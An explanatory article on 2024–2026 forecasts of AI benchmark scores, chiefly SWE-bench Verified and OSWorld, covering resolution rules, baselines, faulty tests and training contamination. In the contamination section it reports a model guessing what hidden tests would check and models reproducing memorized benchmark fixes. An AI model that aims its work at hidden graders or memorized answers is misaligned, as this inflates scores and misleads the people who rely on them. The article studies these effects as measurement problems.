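# Forecasts that overestimated AI benchmark progress, 2024 to 2026

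## What counts as overestimating benchmark progress?

A forecast of AI benchmark progress predicts the score that the best AI system will reach on a given test by a given date. Between 2024 and 2026, online crowds, recruited experts and writers of future scenarios published many such forecasts. Most of the forecasts known to be wrong were too low. Some were too high, or are reputed to have been, and these mainly concern repairing software (the benchmark SWE-bench Verified), operating a desktop computer (OSWorld), solving abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) and completing tasks that take a skilled person a long time.

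A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 problems from Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. For each problem, the system receives the code and a description of a fault, then edits the code to fix it. Automatic tests check the repair, and the system's score is the percentage of problems on which the tests pass. The frontier score is the best score any AI system has reached on a benchmark by a given date, under stated rules. It tends to rise in jumps, when a company releases a new model or somebody builds a better harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts).

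Here, an overestimate is a forecast benchmark score higher than the actual score on the date the forecast was for. This definition covers only scores, which are a poor guide to usefulness, so someone could forecast a score exactly and still think far too highly of the AI agents being tested. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests. METR does not call this a fundamental limit, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

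### How a forecast is settled

A forecasting question's resolution rule determines which score counts. It fixes the date and the source of the result, and often limits cost, attempts and tools. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* allowed any AI system with any harness, provided that it had no systematic unfair advantage over the people who had tried the same tasks. The computing power used for a task could cost no more than a human's wages for the same task. If there was evidence that a model had seen the tasks in training, the organisers could adjust or disqualify its score.

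The limit on attempts matters most in practice. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) excluded this score from their survey, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, because by their account it was the best of five attempts. They accepted only pass@1, meaning one submitted attempt per task, reasoning that a working engineer cannot see the hidden tests. The same survey defined "best score" differently for RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. The starting record there came from a run that made 128 attempts per problem and kept the best one, which qualified because it cost less than paying humans for comparable work.

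A benchmark can also change after the rule for judging a forecast is written. OSWorld's maintainers released a revised version in 2025, and traders on Manifold argued over whether scores on it should count. Eli Lifland, who had to decide, at first favoured using the best available estimate of the score on the original version. The market eventually used the organisers' published figure.

Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) is a straightforward case. Twenty-five people forecast the best score before 2025 on SWE-bench, the benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. The median forecast was 30.9%, and half of the group's probability lay between 29.4% and 34.8%. The result was 29.4%, at the lower edge of that range, so the median forecast was 1.5 points too high.

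### Kinds of forecast

An opt-in survey takes answers from anyone who finds it and chooses to respond. In a play-money market, people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as probabilities. Manifold, for example, uses a currency called mana, which users cannot convert to cash. A forecasting platform has no trading. On Metaculus, anyone can sign up, submit probabilities and earn a score for accuracy, and the site combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Crowd sizes vary enormously. Metaculus also hosted the survey questions described in the next part, and at one count each had three to five forecasters.

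In a recruited expert panel, selected people answer the same kinds of question in repeated waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes one that began in June 2025, with "superforecasters" for comparison. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a US government forecasting tournament.

A dated scenario is a story about the future that gives specific numbers and months. The best known is AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It only loosely reflects what its authors believed. Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, asked Lifland, one of the authors, whether readers should take it as the most likely outcome. Lifland answered that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. The timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when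 the writing began, but his median had moved somewhat later by publication. The team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. Progress can therefore fall short of the scenario without falling short of what every author expected.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Much of the evidence on overestimates comes from one opt-in survey, the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. AI Digest, which publishes AI explainers and demonstrations, ran it with researchers from the AI Futures Project. AI Digest said it ran the survey because people were arguing over whether AI scaling had hit a wall, and forecasts registered in advance would help make sense of what came next.

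The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. It asked them to forecast the best score by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks: RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld, Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems). It also asked about OpenAI's own risk ratings, AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI. All questions were optional, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and helped analyse the results, counted between 345 and 380 respondents on each benchmark. Respondents could also add an 80% interval, a range that they gave an 80% chance of containing the result. Each benchmark received only 127 to 149 usable intervals, so the evidence on intervals covers well under half of the people who answered, who may have been more careful than the rest.

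According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the headline figure for each question is the median of the forecasters' medians. Each forecaster's median is the value they thought equally likely to be too high or too low.

The organisers recruited respondents through Twitter, their mailing list and their own networks. Some well-known AI researchers and forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Peter Wildeford, shared their forecasts, and Binksmith and colleagues suspect that some of their followers also took part. According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Roughly one respondent in seven therefore had more than five years.

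Half of the respondents also named 2030 or earlier as the year by which "high-level machine intelligence" would be 50% likely, and 90% named 2040 or earlier. Epoch AI describes this as machines better and cheaper than people at every task, apparently including robotics, but the survey question specified every *cognitive* task, which is a lower standard. Three quarters of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines above 10%.

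These forecasters were self-selected and came from a community that takes very fast progress seriously. They do not represent AI researchers in general, let alone the public. An overestimate from this group would surprise few people, so an underestimate is more informative.

Two things make the survey's results harder to interpret. First, OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so the medians combine forecasts made before and after the announcement. Of the 413 forecasters on the final leaderboard, 138 answered before it and 275 after. Second, Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, so he kept his own entry on the leaderboard anonymous.

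### Four measures of a miss

Suppose the frontier score on a benchmark is 40% at the time of a forecast. This is the baseline score. The forecaster predicts 80% in 12 months. After 12 months the best system scores 70%, and another system reaches 80% three months later.

The obvious measure is the miss in points: 80 − 70 = 10.

The share of the forecast gain compares the progress that happened with the progress that the forecaster expected:

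(result − baseline) ÷ (forecast − baseline) = (70 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.75.

The delay is the extra time taken to reach the forecast score, here three months. The pace ratio is the forecast time divided by the actual time, here 12 ÷ 15 = 0.8, and a ratio below 1 means progress was slower than forecast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses a multiplier of this kind, in which 1 means progress on schedule and 0.5 means half the speed. A grader can also calculate a ratio before the score reaches 80%, by working out when the forecast path would have passed 70%. A straight line from 40% to 80% passes 70% at month nine, so the ratio is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. A curved path would give a different ratio, so a ratio calculated this early depends on the assumed shape of the path.

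The last criterion is whether the result falls inside the forecaster's stated interval. If the result is inside one forecaster's interval of 65% to 90% but outside another's interval of 75% to 88%, the second forecaster was too confident. Over many questions, about four in five of a good forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the result, although very wide intervals will usually contain it and provide little information.

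Percentage points are also not equally hard to gain all along the scale, so some analysts convert scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks. Every doubling of that ratio then counts as an equal step. A system at 50% solves one task for each one it fails. Doubling the ratio brings it to 67%, doubling again to 80%, and once more to 89%, so each step adds fewer points near the top. On this scale, the actual gain in the invented example was 0.70 of the forecast gain instead of 0.75, because the missing stretch from 70% to 80% was harder than average. The conversion assumes that 100% is within reach. If broken or ambiguous tasks put the ceiling at 90%, for example, the last points below 90% are the hard ones, and the share drops to 0.64.

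Which forecast was worst can depend on the measure. The table compares the example with two other invented forecasts of 80% in 12 months.

| Baseline | Result at 12 months | 80% reached after | Miss in points | Share of gain | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 15 months | 10 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 78% | 24 months | 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 65% | 12.5 months | 15 | 0.25 | 0.96 |

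The forecast from 60% missed badly, both in points and as a share of the gain, but it would have been right had its deadline been two weeks later, when a new model was released. The forecast from 70% missed by only two points, but scores took another year to rise that far. The first pattern occurs when scores jump, and the second when progress slows near a benchmark's ceiling.

### Baselines, and the limits of a single miss

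The share of the gain depends heavily on the baseline, unlike the miss in points. If the true frontier score in the first example had been 50%, and the forecaster had not heard of it, the share would fall from 0.75 to 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. With a true baseline of 60%, the share would be 0.5.

The baselines for these forecasts were uncertain. Binksmith and colleagues told survey respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, but learned afterwards that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, had already measured 45%. On SWE-bench Verified, the baseline was 55% when the survey opened and 62% later in December by the organisers' count. Epoch AI lists 71.7% as the score after o3, a figure the organisers had ruled out. The o3 announcement also moved the FrontierMath baseline from 2% to 24%. A claim that progress was some fraction of the forecast gain should therefore state which baseline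 it uses, and preferably which one the forecaster had in mind.

Even with a clean baseline, one result below a median is weak evidence of bias, because a well-calibrated median should be too high about half the time. On five independent questions, an unbiased forecaster would overestimate at least one 31 times in 32. Overestimating all five would be more suspicious, since the chance of that is 1 in 32, but benchmark questions for the same year are not independent. A single strong model can raise several scores, and Epoch AI notes that performance on these five benchmarks is quite correlated. Five misses in one year may therefore be little more informative than one or two independent misses.

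Readers can also infer little about an individual forecaster from a crowd's median. Epoch AI judged the medians of one survey mostly good, but Cotra, scoring her own entry in that survey on the blog Planned Obsolescence, found that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark.

Selecting forecasts because they were too high makes these problems worse, since such a sample will show overestimation whether or not the forecasters were biased. Showing a bias requires all the forecasts that the same people made at the same time, including the ones nobody complained about. It also requires either errors in a consistent direction across different years and kinds of task, or results that repeatedly fall below the stated intervals.

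## Why did SWE-bench Verified end 2025 below the forecasts?

The clearest overestimate of the period was for SWE-bench Verified. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, but the best score that counted was 80.9%. Several other forecasters' predictions were also too high, some by more.

The scoring is strict because a system earns credit for a problem only if its fix passes every test, and it never sees the tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem has two sets of automatic tests. One set fails on the faulty code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other set passes before the fix and should still pass afterwards, which catches fixes that break something else. The tests come from repairs that human developers had already made to 12 open-source projects, so some of them fit only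 the original developer's solution.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, had many tests of that kind and many vague problem descriptions. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had 1,699 of the original problems each reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500 that seemed sound.

### The forecasts

AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% for mid-2025. AI Futures Project, grading its own scenario, compared this with the 74.5% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored, and called progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow". In a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, a July 2025 blog post, one of the scenario's authors explained that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August and admitted never having made this clear. Waiting until then made little difference, since OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived in August with 74.9%.

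Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, fitted curves to past results instead of asking people. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. They fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings by release date, and an S-shaped curve to convert a rating into a SWE-bench Verified score. Extending the line to January 2026 and converting the resulting rating gave a forecast of 87% for the best agents (85% in one passage of the paper) and 54% for agents in a deliberately plain harness.

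The frontier score of 80.9% can only be compared with the forecast for the best agents. Scores depended heavily on the harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with a plain harness and 62.2% with the best public one, a gap larger than the rise in the frontier score during 2025.

A six-point miss was also normal for this method. When Pimpale and colleagues tried it on six older benchmarks, its typical error was 9.5 points, even though some of those forecasts were for only two months ahead. They expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. They also warned that their forecasts might be too low, because the curves left out the gains from letting models reason for longer.

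The highest of these forecasts came from ten people answering Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025), a question from a Harvard student group on AI safety. Their median was 94.2% in February 2025, and half of their probability lay between 90.5% and 96.9%. The result was far below that range. At one point, the four people who had answered the survey's version of the question on Metaculus had a median of 77.3%, which was too low. The two medians were 17 points apart on essentially the same question, though perhaps at different times, and both groups were too small for their medians to show much about what forecasters in general believed.

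| Forecast | Made | For | Forecast score | Best score | Miss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 |
| AI Digest survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best agents | February 2025 | January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | 6.1 |
| Harvard group on Metaculus | February 2025 | End of 2025 | 94.2% | 80.9% | 13.3 |
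| Four forecasters on Metaculus | Undated | End of 2025 | 77.3% | 80.9% | −3.6 |

Traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* came closer at one stage. They gave a 59% chance to a score between 75% and 85%, where the result fell, but still gave a 36% chance to a score of 85% or more.

### How much of the expected gain arrived?

The survey's 7.1-point miss looks small or large depending on what respondents thought the best score was when they answered. That baseline could have been 55%, 62% or o3's disputed 71.7%.

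| Baseline score | Forecast gain in points | Actual gain in points | Share of gain | Share of gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 33.0 | 25.9 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 62% | 26.0 | 18.9 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 71.7% | 16.3 | 9.2 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

According to the organisers, o3's score was the best of five attempts, which can raise a score substantially. Suppose a model fixes a given fault in 30% of its attempts. If it gets five independent attempts, and the grader runs the hidden tests and keeps any attempt that passes, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The model is no better at repairing software; its score rises because the hidden tests are used to select a successful attempt.

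The 62% score is therefore the best baseline for measuring how fast the counted score rose, because it follows the same rule as the final 80.9%. Measured from 62%, the score rose by a little under three quarters of the expected gain. Using 71.7% as the baseline makes progress look slower than it was, because that was a five-attempt score and the final one was single-attempt.

Epoch AI found that some respondents with lower forecasts started from 55%, probably because the organisers updated the survey's reference figures several weeks after it opened, while others argued from o3's 72%. But the announcement of o3 cannot be the only reason forecasts were too high. Cotra's forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, registered on 13 December 2024, about a week before the announcement, were also too high on nearly every benchmark.

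### Counting parallel attempts

The choice between one attempt and several has an even larger effect on the AI 2027 forecast. Companies often report scores from best-of-N runs, in which a model makes several attempts in parallel and a selection method picks one to submit. If that method is a separate scoring model with no access to the hidden tests, the selection doesn't rely on the answer key, although the run costs more.

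The survey's rule does not clearly exclude such runs. Binksmith and colleagues wrote that they accepted only pass@1, and the fuller rule on Manifold specifically forbids automatically grading several outputs and choosing the best. But like the OSWorld rule, it allows other ways of improving a model's results within a cost limit, so a best-of-N run that stays within that limit and submits a single answer could arguably qualify.

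Commenters on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* made this point at the time. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, scored 72.7% with single attempts and 80.2% with parallel attempts. If the higher figure counts, AI 2027 missed by 4.8 points instead of 10.5.

The baseline then has to change too. AI 2027 did not state one, as one commenter complained. AI Futures Project later used 72%, which looks like o3's disputed score, rounded. When the scenario came out, the best system on the public leaderboard, which accepts only single attempts, had scored about 65%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored 70.3% with parallel attempts.

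| What counts | April 2025 | Best by end of August 2025 | Share of the gain to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As AI Futures Project graded it | 72% | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| Single attempts throughout | 65% | 74.5% | 0.48 |
| Parallel attempts throughout | 70.3% | 80.2% | 0.67 |

If o3's score came from five attempts, the forecasters graded themselves too harshly, because their comparison counts attempts differently at its start and end. Counted consistently, the actual gain was between half and two thirds of the gain they forecast. The forecast was still too high however attempts are counted. Even with parallel attempts, Anthropic reported only 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, a month after the deadline.

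### Why people expected more

Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen survey respondents gave for their forecasts. Some thought that coding problems suited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Others pointed out that AI companies were trying hard to raise this score. Anthropic often put it first when announcing a model, and some people at the companies had the job of raising it. A further argument was that a benchmark usually saturates quickly once scores reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Respondents who reasoned this way started from o3's 72% and forecast a score near 90%.

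Epoch AI thinks all of these arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that scores did not get closer to 90%. The argument from the curve seems the weakest. An S-curve is steepest in the middle, and a benchmark with a ceiling of 100% is already past that point at 72%. The ratio of solved to unsolved problems doubled about 1.4 times as the score rose from 62% to 80.9%. It would have had to double another 0.8 times for the score to reach 88%, only seven points higher. If the ceiling is below 100%, the curve flattens even sooner. Pimpale and colleagues also used an S-curve and assumed a ceiling of 100% for this benchmark.

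The recent trend also encouraged high forecasts. One commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* listed the single-attempt scores of successive Claude Sonnet models: 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October, 62.3% in February 2025 and 72.7% in May. This was a nearly steady rise of 3.5 points a month, and the commenter extended it to 83% by the end of August. By this measure, 85% was a reasonable forecast. But the same trend would have reached about 97% by the end of December, so progress was going to slow at some point, and it did so almost immediately. *SWE-Bench Progression Timeline*, a personal tracking page, attributes the 80.9% to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the frontier rose by about 1.4 points a month after May.

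Progress was also uneven, so any year-end figure depends partly on luck. Traders on Manifold noted that the top score jumped from 54.2% to 62.2% in December 2024, gained a couple of points in early January and then did not move for over two months. Epoch AI mentions chance as a possible explanation for the whole miss and thinks forecasters as a group should not change their views much in response to the miss. A forecaster could overshoot on this question and still do well overall. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came 10th of 413 on the survey's leaderboard, even though SWE-bench Verified was his worst question relative to other forecasters.

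### Did faulty tests cap the score?

If the tests for some problems reject correct fixes, no model can legitimately score 100%, and a forecast near 90% may have been out of reach from the start. Early in 2025, one Manifold trader guessed that the best score would probably pass 90% if 3% of the problems were faulty but not if 7% were.

Epoch AI doubted this explanation. Other analyses suggested that between 5% and 10% of the problems had errors, which would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%. Epoch AI had also run many models on the benchmark, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of them. Both figures are well above 80.9%.

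The 87% figure counts a problem as solved if any of many models ever passed it, so a single model making one attempt at each problem would be unlikely to match it. The figure is also one point below the survey's median of 88%. To reach that median, a system would have had to solve every problem that any model in Epoch AI's collection had ever solved, plus a few more.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description, which made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

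The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. In a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions this name, so a correct fix that calls the function something else fails. Another 18.8% had tests for things that the description left out. For example, one problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single fault, but its tests come from a fix for three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

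59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve any of them fairly, the maximum score would be 83.6%. The best system's 80.9% would then mean it solved about 97% of the valid problems, and scores of 85% and 88% would have been out of reach. The forecasters would have misjudged the quality of the test much more than the progress of AI.

Several facts count against that conclusion. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because they were hard for o3, so the 59.4% flaw rate can't be applied to the other 362, and the 82 flawed problems are only a minimum for the whole set. OpenAI was also judging a benchmark on which a rival's model held the record. More importantly, "extremely difficult or impossible" is weaker than "impossible", and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI itself had identified as almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82 flawed ones, only 51 would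 remain, and the practical ceiling would be about 90%, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

The ceiling explains even less of AI 2027's error. Its forecast was for the summer of 2025, when the best single-attempt score was about 75%. That was nearly nine points below the lowest plausible ceiling, so models were still failing many solvable problems. Faulty tests help explain why progress slowed in the low eighties and why the Harvard group's 94% was so unlikely, but not why scores were already below forecast in August.

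### What the models remembered

GPT-5.2 probably solved some of the "almost impossible" problems by using information memorized during training. One problem from Django, a framework for building websites, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 and a guess that the hidden tests would check for it. The problems and their solutions are public, so they can easily end up in training data, which is known as contamination.

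To see how often models had seen the problems in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach along the way. The models were a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems. Given only a problem's ID, the Gemini model reproduced the entire fix, including line numbers. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and it stopped reporting its own scores.

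Faulty tests lower models' scores and so exaggerate how far AI fell short of the forecasts, but contamination raises scores, so an uncontaminated version of the benchmark would have shown a larger miss. The rule on Manifold allowed the organisers to adjust or disqualify a score that contamination had raised substantially, but the audit came out only after they had settled the question at 80.9%. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination added, so nobody can correct the result for it.

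Contamination also weakens Epoch AI's argument against a ceiling. If a model passed a flawed problem because it had memorized the human solution, the problem counts towards the 87% even though a model that hadn't would probably fail. The ceiling could therefore be below 87% for models that haven't memorized solutions, though it is higher for those that have.

Progress on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, suggests that coding ability in general had not stalled. OpenAI recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified because contamination seemed rarer and milder. In a later review, OpenAI reported that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on its 731 public tasks in eight months. The odds of solving a task therefore doubled about 3.7 times, compared with 1.4 times on SWE-bench Verified in all of 2025. Comparing odds adjusts for scores rising more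 easily in the middle of the range. Some of the difference may come from better harnesses or from faults in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI later audited too.

On 23 February 2026, when OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified, the best score was still 80.9%. The AI 2027 forecast of 85% was almost six months late by then, which puts its pace ratio below 0.5. The survey's forecast of 88% was nearly eight weeks late, with a pace ratio of at most 0.88. Later scores can show how long the delays were, but they are poor evidence of skill. Any score above 83.6% must include some problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered flawed, and a model may have passed those by guessing well or remembering the answer.

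## Did forecasters expect too much of computer-use agents?

AI 2027's forecast of mid-2025 scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, was also too high, but scores reached the forecast level by October. At the end of the year, the best score was 12.6 points above the median forecast in the AI Digest survey.

### What OSWorld tests

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released the OSWorld benchmark in April 2024. It has 369 tasks, but most evaluations use 361, leaving out eight that involve Google Drive. Each task takes place on an internet-connected virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The model receives an instruction and either a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a text description of the windows, buttons and fields on the screen. It writes short Python commands to move the mouse, click and type.

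In one task, the agent must duplicate the last two slides of a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart of PowerPoint. It might select the slides in the side panel, copy them, paste them at the end and save the file. When the agent reports that it has finished, a script checks whether the machine is in the required state, regardless of the steps taken. A half-finished task normally scores zero. About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, usually because the program lacks the necessary feature, and the agent passes these only by saying they can't be done.

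Most of the tasks are short. Epoch AI, reviewing the benchmark, noted that the median task needs at least six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and that human testers took a median of two minutes. The testers, who were college students, completed about 72% of the tasks. Epoch AI assumes they failed the rest because of a mixture of unclear instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks. An AI system can therefore score above 72% without being better with computers than a practised office worker.

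### A missed summer and a beaten median

In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) forecast that agents would score 65% on the OSWorld benchmark in mid-2025, up from 38% for OpenAI's Operator, then the best system. By mid-July the record was 45.2%, and *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* suggested that the scenario's benchmark forecasts might take six months to come true instead of three.

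In the scenario, "mid-2025" meant the end of August. The best score by then was 60.8%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the company's dated copy of the official results. The forecast was 4.2 points too high.

The record passed 65% on 3 October, exactly six months after AI 2027 came out. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a blog post from that week, credits the 69.9% score to Agent S3, a harness that ran GPT-5 ten times on each task and submitted one of the results. The forecast had allowed about 150 days and the score took 183, so the pace ratio was 0.82. The post concluded that AI was behind the scenario by "weeks, not months". If such best-of-N runs are excluded, however, the first score above 65% on the leaderboard dates from 11 December, more than three months late, and the ratio falls to 0.60.

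The survey's respondents expected too little of computer-use agents. Their median forecast was that the best score would rise from 24.5% to 60% by the end of 2025. It reached 72.6%, so the actual gain was 1.35 times the forecast gain. Epoch AI first reported the result as 66.3%, and that figure still appears in the appendix to its analysis. The best score passed 60% in early August, almost five months earlier than the median forecast.

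| Forecast | Made | For | Forecast score | Best score | Miss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | 65% | 60.8% | 4.2 |
| AI Digest survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| Metaculus, 11 forecasters | June 2025 | End of 2025 | 72.3% | 72.6% | −0.3 |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Early 2026 | 80% | 80.4% | −0.4 |

AI 2027's forecast was too high and the survey's median was too low because they implied different rates of progress. The survey's median implied a rise of about 3 points a month through 2025, while AI 2027's forecast required about 5.5 points a month between April and the end of August. The record score rose by about 4.2 points a month up to December, whether measured from the survey's baseline or from Operator's 38%.

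The Metaculus forecasters were almost exactly right. Their last estimate, from 12 people, was 71.9%, with half of their probability between 62.9% and 82.3%. They had an advantage over the survey's respondents because by June they had seen half a year of progress. But a very small cash-prize version of the Manifold market, which closed in February 2025, also had a median between 70% and 80%. Both groups were too small for their results to be strong evidence of skill.

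The survey's respondents disagreed widely about OSWorld. According to Epoch AI, those with high forecasts saw the tasks as engineering problems that enough time and effort would solve, while those with low forecasts thought the tasks depended on understanding images, which language models were bad at. Respondents' 80% intervals were wide, and 85.8% of them contained the result, although Epoch AI probably calculated this share before it corrected the result to 72.6%.

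### Which systems should count?

The 72.6% also came from Agent S3, this time using two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, with ten runs per task. The survey's rule barred using the official scoring script to pick the best attempt. One trader on Manifold argued that Agent S3 complied because it chose among its runs without access to that script, much as a person considers several approaches before acting. The organisers counted the score.

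It is less clear whether it stayed within the cost limit, which was a person's wages for the same task. At $30 an hour, two minutes of work cost a dollar, and that dollar would have to cover ten runs of up to 100 steps each. Harness developers didn't always publish their costs. One trader thought CoACT-1, the record holder in August, should qualify, but noted that its developers had not reported any costs.

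The best score depends on which systems count as eligible. Some harnesses let the agent run code directly as well as use the mouse and keyboard, and some add a second model to plan or to locate buttons. The table gives the best result on Yutori's leaderboard under each of four definitions.

| What counts | End of August 2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All verified results | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Single runs | 60.8% | 67.1% |
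| Single runs without direct use of code | 56.0% | 67.1% |
| One model working from the screen alone | 43.9% | 62.9% |

Every figure for August is below AI 2027's 65%, and every figure for December is above the survey's 60%. The size of the August miss varies greatly from row to row. AI 2027's footnote was attached to a passage about the computer-using assistants that companies advertise, and it used Operator as its example. The last row is arguably the fairest comparison for a product of that kind, and it puts the forecast 21 points too high. The survey asked for the best score by any method, so the top row suits it better.

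Leaderboard dates can be later than release dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025 with a reported score of about 62%, but its verified score of 62.9% is dated 31 October.

### The test changed in July

All of these results come from a version of OSWorld that did not exist when the survey's respondents and *AI 2027* made their forecasts. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the revision, published on 28 July 2025. About ten people spent roughly two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Many of the scoring scripts had rejected correct work. In one task, the user wants double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and an agent could reasonably include or skip the empty line between them. The new script accepts both. In other tasks, agents had found ways to do what the designers had marked as impossible.

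XLANG Lab wrote that it mainly changed the scripts, to keep scores comparable, and reworded tasks only when it had to. Epoch AI described the revision as larger, with updates to most of the instructions as well as the scripts. It found that another 10% of the instructions had changed since then, and warned that such corrections can make models appear to improve when only the test has changed.

The revision also changed who ran the tests. Before July, developers reported their own scores, and XLANG Lab complained that some had altered tasks to score higher. XLANG Lab itself runs the systems on the verified leaderboard.

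If the repairs made OSWorld easier, AI 2027's miss was larger than 4.2 points and the survey's underestimate was smaller than 12.6. Results from systems tested on both versions conflict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26% to 28% on the original and nearly 36% on the revision, according to a trader on Manifold. Operator's score fell from 32.6% to about 31% with a limit of 50 steps, and from 36% to about 31% with 100 steps. The 38% that AI 2027 cited for Operator allowed 200 steps, according to a commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027*, so part of the apparent decline from that score came from the lower limit.

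Another commenter there put the GTA1 harness, running GPT-5, at 55.6% on the original, while Yutori lists it at 63.4% on the revision. The commenter had argued from such gaps that progress was far behind the AI 2027 forecast, but withdrew the claim after learning that some systems scored higher on the revision and others scored lower.

In the worst case for AI progress, the revision added about 8 points to every score, as it seems to have done for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GTA1. The best result in August would then have been about 53% on the original test, 12 points below AI 2027's forecast. The year-end result would have been about 65%, still above the survey's median. Excluding best-of-N runs as well would lower the year-end result to about 59%, almost exactly the survey's median. The survey's forecast was therefore not clearly too high under any of these assumptions.

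### Websites and shortcuts

About 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live websites, so their difficulty can change without anyone editing the benchmark. One task asks for the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor. Its script looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a site redesign could make the task unsolvable. XLANG Lab also found sites that blocked automated visitors or required proof that the user was human. Speedtest.net had removed the export button that one task required.

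These faults lower scores and accumulate until somebody repairs them. In July 2025, a commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* thought OSWorld might saturate at around 70% for this reason, and that the benchmark would probably get worse with time.

Other tasks were easier than they looked. Epoch AI found that an agent could complete about 15% of the benchmark's tasks by typing commands in a terminal, without using the graphical interface. In another 30%, commands and Python scripts could replace much of the clicking. For example, a person asked to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it would use the spreadsheet program, but an agent can edit the file with a few lines of Python and still pass the scoring script.

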